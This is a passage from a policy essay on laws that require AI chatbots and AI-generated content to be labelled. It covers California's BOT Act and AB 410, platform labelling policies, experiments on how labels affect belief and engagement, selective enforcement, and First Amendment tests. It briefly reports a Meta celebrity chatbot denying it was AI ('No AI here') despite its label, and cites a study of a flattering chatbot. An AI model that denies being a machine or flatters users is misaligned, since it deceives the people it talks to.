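The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* also summarises McAdams's second theory, that people learn from a law what others believe. Legislators have reason to know what voters dislike, so a new ban suggests that many people disapprove of the conduct. People who want to avoid even unspoken disapproval then have a reason to stop.

If the founder of a chatbot company believes that customers don't care whether they are talking to a machine, a nearly unanimous vote for disclosure by legislators of both parties is some evidence to the contrary. The evidence is weaker if lobbyists shaped the text. In several American states, legislators considered bills that exempted chatbots built into larger services. Such an exemption probably shows only what large companies asked for, but a founder could conclude from it that people don't mind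 undisclosed assistants in their messaging apps.

### Obeying a legitimate authority

Some people obey the law because they think the authorities are entitled to make rules. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), after interviewing residents of Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. People who regarded the legal authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and this belief mattered more than their fear of being caught. In Tyler's account, legitimacy depends heavily on whether people think the authorities treat them fairly.

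An unenforceable labelling law could have the most effect on hobbyists. Someone who runs an account that posts tide times has no reason to hide that it is automated, and may label it simply because the law requires it. But they have to know about the rule and understand it, which is easier with a short law like the BOT Act than with the several tests in Article 50. They may also feel less obliged to comply if the largest companies have obtained exemptions. An operator in another country has little reason to regard California's legislature as an authority.

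### Suppliers, lawyers, contracts and lawsuits

A labelling law can also spread through ordinary business arrangements, without changing anyone's moral views. Suppliers are probably the most important channel. A dentist who wants a chatbot for appointments usually buys one, and the software company may sell the same product to clinics in twenty states. Putting "I am an AI assistant" in every opening message is cheaper for the company than maintaining a separate version for each state, so the dentist ends up complying with laws she has never heard of.

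Company lawyers are also unlikely to base their advice on the $2.50. A lawyer reviewing a bank's new chatbot will normally advise the bank to obey a clear legal duty when doing so takes only one sentence, because a known violation can look terrible in a later dispute. Insurers could add pressure by charging more to cover undisclosed chatbots or by excluding them, though this is a prediction based on their incentives, not an established practice.

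Contracts can bind people whom the statute does not. A clinic that is liable for its chatbot can make the supplier promise that the bot will identify itself as a bot. Platforms impose duties through their terms of service. Gao and colleagues report that OnlyFans requires a clear caption on all AI-generated content, and that Vimeo warns creators who repeatedly fail to disclose it that they may lose their accounts. A platform can suspend an account without going to court, and its rules can cover a private individual whom Article 50 exempts. But a platform, like a regulator, can't enforce a labelling rule against an unlabelled post if it can't tell that the post is machine-generated.

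A missing label can also cost a company money in a lawsuit. If a patient acts on bad advice from a chatbot that passed for a nurse, her lawyer can cite the missing disclosure, and in many American courts violating a safety statute helps prove negligence. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 claim, and the missing label raises the company's chance of losing by ten percentage points. Leaving out the label then costs an average of $5 a conversation, twice the amount in the earlier example.

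Lawsuits and suspended accounts are penalties, even though the state doesn't impose them. They count against the claim that a labelling law works without enforcement, but they support the more modest claim that the number of public prosecutions understates the pressure to comply. They also work only if someone can find the operator.

### AB 410

California came close to adopting a law that would have tested these ideas. Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025 to extend the BOT Act to all bots that people could mistake for humans.

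The amended bill would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously with another person to ensure that the bot identified itself in its first message, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not try to mislead anyone about its identity. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the definition of a bot as covering accounts and applications whose posts or actions were substantially all the output of generative AI. The autonomy requirement was meant to exempt bots under some human oversight. The bill would also have repealed the BOT Act's statement that the Act imposes no duty on online platforms. If violators had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, the expected penalty would have been one dollar per violation.

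The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. The Appropriations Committee then moved it to the suspense file, where it keeps bills with significant possible costs for a later decision. The committee held it there on 29 August, and the bill went no further. The committee's analysis had raised concerns only about cost, chiefly from extra court cases.

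The Judiciary Committee listed Microsoft as a supporter and listed no known opponents, although the Assembly committee had earlier recorded opposition from Oakland Privacy and a free-speech objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Microsoft's support fits the coordination theory, since a company that already discloses its chatbots loses little if its rivals have to do the same.

The first duty would mostly have required what companies already did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described disclosure of being artificial as the industry standard for language models and customer-service bots. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama showed users a notice that they were AI before use. ChatGPT had no such opening notice, but it permanently displayed a reminder that its answers might be wrong.

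AB 410's duty to answer truthfully would have changed more. The Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes WIRED's tests of Meta chatbots modelled on celebrities. Meta had put "AI by Meta" under each bot's picture, along with a notice that AI generated the messages. But when WIRED asked a bot modelled on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, the bot replied that it was a private chef and added "No AI here". Meta defended itself by pointing to the labels. Meta's voluntary labelling had not stopped the bot from contradicting the label, and AB 410 would have given users a clear legal rule to cite.

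In a passage on scam calls with AI voices, the Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill probably would not make bad actors disclose their bots. But it argued that disclosure by everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more watchful. It was especially worried about Americans over 60, who lost about $3.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2023.

That argument is plausible but incomplete. An elderly woman whose pharmacy, bank and electricity company all call with labelled AI voices will learn that a machine can sound like a person. She may then be more suspicious when someone who sounds like her grandson asks for money. But she could instead learn that AI callers always identify themselves as AI, and conclude that an unlabelled voice must be human. The committee cited no study showing which lesson people draw. If many draw the second, honest companies' labels would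 make the scammer more convincing.

### Labels that came before the duties

Supporters can point out that many companies began labelling before any law required them to. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen platforms had policies on disclosing or labelling AI content, 14 had rules or recommendations for users, and 13 said they applied labels automatically. Few of them had a general legal duty to do any of this. China's measures did not take effect until that September, Article 50 does not bind platforms that only carry other people's posts, and California had not yet passed the platform duty that begins in 2027.

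The count somewhat overstates how many companies had made this choice, because the 18 platforms belong to 16 companies, and Meta owns three of them: Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Only five platforms threatened penalties for repeated failure to disclose, and three of those were Meta's. The study covers what platforms published, and Gao and colleagues caution that what the platforms do may differ.

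Companies may have been preparing for laws they expected. In 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act and California passed its AI Transparency Act. This explanation is strong for providers of image generators, which knew they would soon have to mark their output. It is weaker for social networks, which faced no comparable upcoming duty in the EU or California. They did face some pressure, since the EU's Digital Services Act listed prominent marking of realistic fakes among the measures the largest platforms might take to reduce serious risks. A platform may also have hoped that voluntary labels would persuade legislators not to regulate it.

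The details of the policies also suggest other motives. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, Vimeo and TikTok concentrated on realistic content that could mislead viewers, which is close to what the EU requires deployers to label. These platforms may have been anticipating the law or responding to the same public worry that produced it. DeviantArt, Pixiv and Medium were more concerned with authorship. They wanted to separate human work from machine work and protect the creators who supply their content.

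Yelp banned reviews drafted with AI and Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts, going further than any labelling law. Stack Overflow reasoned that people who wanted an answer from a chatbot could already have asked one. Both sites are useful because people write the reviews and answers, so a commercial motive explains the bans much better than fear of regulation does.

Early adoption therefore shows that many companies find labels affordable and sometimes useful. It is much weaker evidence that laws change behaviour without enforcement, because some of these companies would have labelled anyway. Companies that had not chosen to label, such as those behind the other 22 platforms, provide a better test. If they add labels after a law passes but before anyone enforces it, commercial motives alone are a less likely explanation.

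### Operators who have no reason to care

These mechanisms will probably fail if the operator is anonymous. People can't shame an operator they can't identify, and an operator who plans to discard an account soon doesn't mind if people stop trusting it. Someone working alone with a downloaded model also has no company lawyer, and probably no supplier who switches disclosure on by default.

They should also fail if the people whose opinion matters to the operator don't disapprove of unlabelled bots, even if the operator knows that the wider public does. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law depends partly on the groups they belong to. A member of an online group that admires successful hoaxes may gain status by running an undetected bot. Political activists may excuse their own side's bots even if they condemn their opponents' bots.

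The hardest obstacle is that some people gain from deception. Drivers want to know which side of the road to use, and an honest bank loses little by identifying its chatbot, but a scammer who imitates a grandson earns nothing if the call begins with a disclosure. A clearer standard or a friendlier reminder will not change that, and may even help scammers, who would learn which labels people expect and therefore which to leave out.

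The mattress company is a less certain case. It gains from deception, but it has a name, employees and suppliers. Its advertising agency may refuse to run fifty undisclosed accounts because the contract would make it share the blame, and a software firm may sell the company only bots that identify themselves. The company could still find a less careful contractor or run the accounts itself, but an employee might later tell a prosecutor.

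## The case that a labelling law obeyed only in part does harm

If banks and pharmacies label their machine-generated messages and a mattress company doesn't, readers see a mixture of labelled and unlabelled machine content. Critics argue that this can be worse than having no labels. They say it makes unlabelled fakes more believable, reduces honest posters' sales and the attention they get, leads readers to ignore labels, and lets officials choose whom to punish. Experiments have tested the first two claims fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the others.

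### Whether unlabelled fakes become more believable

The first worry comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that when some headlines carried a warning, people believed the unmarked ones slightly more. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on manipulated media would also make everything else look genuine. Researchers now call this implied authenticity.

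*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested whether labelling only some AI images makes people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Each of 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered, and rated whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" depending on the group. Both labels lowered the ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

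Much of that rise seems to have come from the real photographs, whose ratings went up by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images went up by only 0.011, which could easily be chance, and the study was too small to establish whether the two increases differed. Greater trust in real photographs is good, so this experiment is weak evidence of harm.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of fakes that must be labelled before labels reduce total belief in fakes. If each labelled fake loses 0.091 in credibility and each unlabelled one gains the full 0.019, that share is about 17%. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four large platforms, found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes it identified in high-risk subjects, which is well above that level. But the estimate treats all fakes as equally harmful. If only 5% of the fakes meant to deceive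 carry a label, the same arithmetic gives a small net increase in belief in them.

A second experiment found a different side effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. Labels helped people slightly with false claims illustrated with AI images, which they correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

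Participants seem to have taken the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, though it only described the picture. Someone who posts a real photograph of an old flood and says it happened this morning could therefore benefit from a labelling law without breaking it. This problem does not depend on partial obedience, because one of the two groups that saw labels saw them on every AI image. In the other group, a third of the AI images had no label, and people believed more of the false claims that came with AI images. That may only mean that they had fewer warnings, not that the unlabelled fakes had become more convincing.

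Other results conflict. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 participants in all, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic and that labels reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Their analysis suggests that seeing labels made people assume an unlabelled picture was human-made but also made them more suspicious of pictures in general, and that these effects cancelled out.

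The effect on unlabelled fakes is therefore probably small, and may be zero in some settings. All four studies used images. For text, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines. None of these experiments tested phone calls, so they don't show whether an elderly woman used to labelled AI voices would be quicker to trust a scammer who sounds like her grandson.

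### Labels for genuine photographs

Some supporters of labelling would mark genuine content too, so that readers have less reason to treat a missing AI label as proof that a picture is real. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some headlines, the extra belief in unmarked headlines disappeared. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose provenance metadata supports it. California's rule for new cameras and phones, which starts in 2028, should make such metadata more common.

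However, "Verified" indicated that somebody had checked the headline, whereas a camera label shows only how a picture originated. The old flood photograph would qualify for a camera label, which could make its false caption more convincing, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people already read too much into AI labels. Real pictures from older phones would lack the label and might look suspicious. Text has no equivalent, because no device can prove that the person typing a comment composed it.

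### Whether labels change what people believe

If a label makes no difference to readers, it hardly matters whether a deceiver leaves it out, and there is less reason to spend money on enforcement. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on whether a deepfake still influences people who have been told that it is fake. The experiments did not test implied authenticity.

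In the second experiment, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Among people who watched the deepfake without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of the video. The figure fell to 47.1% among those warned that this particular video was a deepfake, and was 10.4% when background noise hid the confession. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence. In the third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, a warning reduced the figure from 87.5% to 56%. Across the three experiments, roughly half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

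The fictional setting may explain part of this. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants, who knew nothing else about John Carter, may have treated the video as a clue in a story. The groups were also small, with 34 to 40 people in each of the second experiment's main conditions. Still, a warning that halves a fake's influence is useful, and this one was more forceful than the labels most laws require. The same warning also made people less likely to rely on a real video. Of the people who saw a real video of the confession, 89.7% judged Carter guilty because of it, but only 65.8% did so after being told it was a deepfake. A false AI label could therefore help a politician who was caught on camera.

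Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed Americans AI-written messages about four policy questions, including geoengineering and the pay of college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far readers changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

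PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* lists some limits, including that the data came from 2024, the sample was American, and the messages were based on facts. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain one. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found something similar with a representative sample of British adults. A label made an article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but not support for it. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. Most of these experiments found the opposite for false content, so the study needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

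Chatbot disclosure may also change little when people already know what they are talking to. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 participants. A basic AI notice had no measurable effect on what people thought of the system. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust but did little to make them less susceptible to its advice. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) warn in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* that reminding users of companion apps that they are talking to an AI can even increase trust, particularly among socially anxious people, who may confide more in a machine. They prefer disclosures that explain what the system can't do, perhaps given during intimate conversations instead of at fixed intervals.

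Supporters can answer that a label can be useful without making an argument less persuasive. If a machine writes a sound case against a bus depot, readers have no reason to reject it because a machine wrote it. The two hundred comments in the voices of worried residents are deceptive mainly because the residents don't exist. A label on each comment would tell voters that the opposition might be one man with a laptop. Gallegos and colleagues did not test that kind of deception, so although their result is a good reason not to expect labels to protect people from persuasion, it does little to justify letting bots go unidentified. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, takes a similar view in its policy brief on the findings, *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*. It says labels may improve transparency but may not be enough on their own, and suggests looking at media literacy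 education and at reducing the reach of AI content.

### What labels cost honest users

The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), which used data on more than 6,200 customers randomly assigned to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

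Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot did as well as skilled staff when it was not disclosed. The result is not a reliable estimate of the effect of disclosure now, because few people had talked to a capable chatbot at the time, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. The calls were also unsolicited, whereas customers who open a help-desk chat have chosen to be there. But even a much smaller loss would give a company a reason not to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

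Disclosing later in the call also reduced the damage. Article 50 would prohibit that in the EU, but Utah's general rule would often allow it, because an ordinary business can wait until the customer asks. Companies will prefer Utah's approach, but it allows customers to come to trust the bot before they know it is one.

Labelled posts seem to lose much less than labelled sales calls. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight experiments. They found that labels reduced likes, comments and similar responses. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* gives the loss as 7% to 8% of likes, and Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* puts the TikTok sample at more than 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts. In the experiments, the loss seemed to come from viewers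 feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality did not explain it.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments using Instagram profiles, with 325 and 371 participants. People responded less to posts labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced than to posts labelled as human work, especially when the content was emotional (Sørensen, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*). A label would therefore probably reduce engagement with a charity appeal more than with a bus timetable.

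When labels reduce engagement, creators who leave them out gain an advantage. Suppose two travel channels post similar AI-made videos that would each get 10,000 likes. If only one channel labels its video, it gets about 9,250 likes while the other still gets 10,000. If the platform recommends videos partly based on likes, the gap will grow, and the honest channel has a reason to stop labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues also note that lost engagement could discourage disclosure. The dishonest channel may benefit further if viewers assume from the missing label that a person made the video.

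The penalty may last as long as human and machine work compete for the same readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. It also describes research showing that people distrust AI-written content when they believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some is not. This distrust can be rational. If viewers value a travel video because somebody went to the place, the label gives them information they want, and the lost likes show that the label is working.

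Supporters therefore look for ways to remove the advantage of hiding AI use. If a platform labels files automatically from their metadata, neither travel channel decides whether to disclose, though a channel can still avoid the label by stripping the metadata. Carney and colleagues found that disclosures suggesting greater effort reduced the loss, so a more detailed label such as "script and research by our team, pictures by AI" might do better than "AI-generated". *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study of 105 people, found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent and did not change engagement. It compared shorter labels with longer ones, so it does not show that adding a label leaves engagement unchanged.

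Narrowing the duty to label would also help. Article 50's exemptions for standard editing and editor-checked text already spare many honest publishers from adding labels that would give readers little useful information. The exemptions don't help a company whose sales bot talks to customers, because the duty there exists so that customers know they are talking to a machine.

### Labels that people stop noticing

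Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that if AI labels appear on everything, people will stop noticing them and will scroll past the one that matters during an election or a breaking news story. A cartoon cat and a fake speech by a prime minister carry the same wording. If people see fifty labelled cartoons for every labelled fake speech, they learn that the label seldom matters.

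Irfan compares AI labels with cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. The banners were supposed to give people a real choice. Irfan points to experiments in which the banner's design strongly affected what people chose and many people came to accept everything on every site, which looks more like habit than informed consent. European data protection authorities eventually had to issue guidance on designs that mislead people or wear them down, because a notice alone had not been enough.

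The comparison with cookie banners is useful but imperfect. A banner gets in the way until the visitor clicks, and accepting is often the quickest way to remove it. An AI label requires no action, so people have less reason to resent it but can miss it more easily. The cookie evidence is mainly about what people click, so it can't establish how quickly they would stop noticing a small label beside a video.

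Direct evidence about AI labels is limited. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people and found that many had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them, perhaps because the labels were hard to find. Irfan notes that on YouTube the disclosure often appears only in the expanded description. The experiments on belief can't test fatigue well, because participants typically look at one or two dozen posts in about ten minutes. A proper test would follow the same people for months. Pawelczyk and colleagues have run follow-up studies that track eye movements during scrolling, which should help to distinguish people who miss a label from people who see it and don't think about it.

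Label fatigue would also weaken some of the other objections, because a label that nobody notices can't make unlabelled posts look more authentic or greatly reduce an honest creator's likes. Critics can't simply add these harms together, though they can still argue that the harms come at different times or affect different readers.

Irfan proposes better label design, with the same kind of label in the same place on every platform, and independent tests of whether people understand it. One test would measure how often people wrongly conclude that unlabelled content has been checked. Regulators could run such tests fairly cheaply and change a failing label before a law makes millions of people use it. Restricting visible labels to realistic fakes and content published without human review, roughly as the EU does, would also leave people with fewer labels to ignore.

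### Choosing whom to punish

When thousands of people break a law, officials can afford to pursue only a few of them and must choose whom to pursue. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US Attorney General, warned federal prosecutors that with so many offences on the books, a prosecutor could pick someone he disliked and then look for a crime to charge him with.

Suppose a state requires a label on every AI-written post, and 600 people in one city ignore the rule when they argue about local politics. The city's lawyers can afford to bring only three cases, and they choose three critics of the mayor. All three have broken the law, so the charges are accurate. At $2,500 a violation, a critic with 200 unlabelled posts could face a claim for $500,000, and might agree to stop posting before a court heard the case.

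The US Supreme Court recognised the problem of selective enforcement in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), which concerned a San Francisco rule that people needed permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials had refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all of the roughly 80 others. The Court held that a rule that looks fair can still be unlawful if officials apply it in this way.

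Such bias is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court required defendants who alleged racial bias to produce some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of another race before they could obtain the government's files. To show that the city had ignored similar offenders, a blogger accused of leaving out a label would also have to prove that machines wrote other people's unlabelled posts, which regulators themselves find hard to do.

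So far, this objection rests more on the history of other laws than on how officials have enforced labelling laws. China has punished far more people than other countries, but the Cyberspace Administration's totals don't show how it chose the accounts, so they could reflect either fair or selective enforcement. The newer laws in Europe and the United States have produced too few cases to show a pattern.

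Regulators can limit the danger of biased enforcement by choosing targets in ways that outsiders can check. They could audit every provider above a published size, choose smaller ones at random, and send a warning before seeking a fine. These measures work less well for anonymous posts, because those cases usually begin with a complaint, and complainants may have political motives.

A narrower offence protects individuals better. Because the BOT Act requires intent to deceive, a prosecutor can't use it against a hobbyist who merely forgot a label. However, a narrow law does less to establish a general habit of disclosure. AB 410's wider duty might have done more, but it would also have exposed a hobbyist to penalties for running an undisclosed bot that answers questions about the tides.

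## Free speech and federal limits on enforcing these laws in the United States

An American blogger who faces a penalty for an unlabelled post can challenge the law itself as well as how officials apply it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and a required label is compelled speech. Congress can also override state laws, and all the American labelling laws described so far are state laws.

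### Three tests for a compelled label

A law can compel speech even if the statement it requires is true. If a disclosure law makes a shop tell customers that its sales assistant is software when it would rather not, the state must be able to justify the requirement. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether the state can do so depends largely on which of three tests the court applies.

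The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test. The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), also covers commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law compels noncommercial speech. The state then needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

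Judges disagree about which disclosures the lenient *Zauderer* test covers. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. Courts have since struck down warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate may cause cancer, reasoning that scientists dispute the risk. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. Some judges would apply the test only to disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech.

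A chatbot notice could pass even that narrow version, because it stops customers from mistaking software for staff. A label that calls a post "suspected" AI content, as China's rules provide, would be harder to defend in an American court, because the platform would have to state a judgement, which may be wrong, about somebody else's speech.

### The same label on three accounts

Suppose a state requires every bot, including a shop's sales chatbot, to display the words "This account is automated". The notice is true and short, so it should pass *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would also have to show that the notice helps customers and is not excessive. One notice at the start of a chat would probably pass, but a notice before every reply might not. Under strict scrutiny, the shop would have a real chance of winning, since the state could instead punish only the chatbots that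 mislead customers. However, a court would have little reason to apply strict scrutiny to a chatbot whose purpose is to sell things.

Now suppose the man who opposes the bus depot has a program post his comments automatically. The notice is just as true and short, so it might pass either commercial test, but neither applies because he is not selling anything. Under strict scrutiny, the state can cite its compelling interest in fair elections, because voters are about to decide on the depot. It must also show that a less restrictive measure would not work, which makes the outcome hard to predict. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on campaign advertisements, helps the state. If no vote were approaching, the state would need a different justification.

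The third account is anonymous and posts jokes about the mayor. Much of the humour comes from readers not knowing whether a person or a program writes them. A notice would undercut that humour, so a court might find it unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, and more extensive than necessary under *Central Hudson*. Under strict scrutiny, which is the likely test, the state would need a compelling reason to require the notice and would probably lose. If a person types every joke, the law doesn't require a notice, but the satirist may have to prove that.

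### Clearing an accused account

Lamo and Calo (2019) give the fullest account of this problem in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They argue that the threat to speech arises when somebody tries to enforce a disclosure rule. They accept that the rule itself looks harmless, because a labelled bot can still carry any message and its operator does not have to give a name.

In Lamo and Calo's example, a Twitter account often posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of them, who is up for re-election, notices that it keeps sending his followers variations on the same complaint. He suspects a bot and refers the account to a prosecutor. If the account is a bot, the prosecutor needs Twitter to identify the operator before bringing charges. If a person writes the posts, that person has to come forward and prove they wrote them. Lamo and Calo expected virtually every case to involve unmasking, because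 nobody could verify that an account holder was a person without finding out who they were.

American law strongly protects anonymous speakers. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring names and addresses on handbills, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it struck down a similar rule for campaign leaflets. The exceptions are narrow. In defamation suits, for example, courts commonly require notice to the critic and evidence for the claim before ordering a platform to identify the critic. Lamo and Calo found no comparable procedure in any proposed bot law.

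A platform could certify that an account belongs to a human without publishing the person's name, or a trusted third party could vouch for the account. Legislators could also penalise people who falsely report a critic as a bot to silence them. But a prosecutor does not have to accept a platform's word unless the law requires it. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* that governments could only identify bots reliably if they could easily find out where, when and how people made every post, which would end anonymous speech online.

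The argument has become stronger since 2019. Lamo and Calo noted that people could then often prove they were human by holding a conversation, but language models can now hold one too. A law that requires labels on AI-written text puts an accused person in an even worse position, because giving her name proves that she exists but not that she wrote the post. Detectors can't prove who wrote it either, since they sometimes flag human writing and are least reliable on short posts.

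However, the prosecutor still has to prove the case in court, so the accused could stay silent and win. The main danger comes during the investigation, when a subpoena to the platform may reveal her name long before any trial. Legislators could require a judge to review the evidence before the platform hands over the name. That would protect many critics, but also some bots. The argument is also weak against duties on AI companies, because an inspector can test an image generator without learning any user's name.

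### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Lamo and Calo also object that bot laws are poorly matched to their purposes. A rule for all bots would cover art such as @MagicRealismBot, an account that posted ideas for magical-realist stories and may or may not have been automated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that a blanket rule could harm people with disabilities who post through voice-to-text software.

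A label may also fail to prevent the harm. Thousands of bots can make a politician look popular or flood a discussion with abuse even if each one is labelled on its profile. This objection is weaker in the bus depot example, where the deception depends on readers believing that the posts come from two hundred separate residents.

Legislators can avoid making a law too broad by covering only sales and elections, as California did in the BOT Act, but this weakens another defence. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules on the time, place or manner of speech, such as a limit on the volume of a concert, but only if the rules apply regardless of what people say. A law that singles out sales and election messages doesn't meet that condition, so the state has to defend it as a rule that compels speech. Lamo and Calo still prefer narrow laws, each with its own justification, and suggest starting with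 commercial bots.

They also object that labels make bot speech easy to filter. Platforms might ban all bots to avoid disputes over who is human, and foreign governments could use American labels to block bots that criticise them. Yelp and Stack Overflow have since banned AI-written contributions, but both had commercial reasons, so the bans are poor evidence that labelling laws cause censorship.

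### The objection to AB 410

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 410, a failed California bill to widen the BOT Act. According to a summary of its letter by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Foundation argued that requiring disclosure from all chatbots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. Some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, and people also write the code for more sophisticated ones, so on this view a rule for bots restricts the people who speak through them.

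The committee called both claims debatable. It agreed that a program with scripted answers conveys its programmer's speech, and it had raised free-speech concerns when considering the original BOT Act in 2018. But a generative model derives its own patterns from vast amounts of data, and its developers cannot fully predict what it will write. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology may weaken the connection between an AI system's actions and a human being's right to speak. It also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein's remark that a toaster has no First Amendment rights and that it is hard to see why ChatGPT would.

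Sunstein added, however, that restrictions on AI speech might violate people's rights, and the committee conceded that some bots might follow a person's message closely enough to raise that problem. The weaker connection between a bot's words and a person's message is also a better defence for a law that restricts what a bot says than for one that requires a label. The amended AB 410 would have required the person or company using the bot to add a sentence, and both people and companies have First Amendment rights.

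The committee also argued that a bot could discuss any subject as long as it identified itself, and that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine. It quoted a federal appeals court in New York, which had said that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly and routinely uphold them. That quotation is less helpful in California, because the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

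AB 410 would therefore probably have survived a legal challenge as applied to bots used by shops and help desks, but it would have been vulnerable as applied to political and artistic bots. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests that legislators could reduce the same risk for the BOT Act by widening its commercial part, which would make the Act look less like an attempt to target political speech.

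### The election deepfake cases

Courts have struck down one California labelling requirement. AB 2839, passed in 2024, banned certain deceptive images, audio and video about elections and let anyone who received them sue. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a notice that they had manipulated the material for satire or parody. Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", challenged the law. Kelly Chang Rickert and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the case. Kohls and The Babylon Bee had used AI to imitate politicians' voices in parody advertisements.

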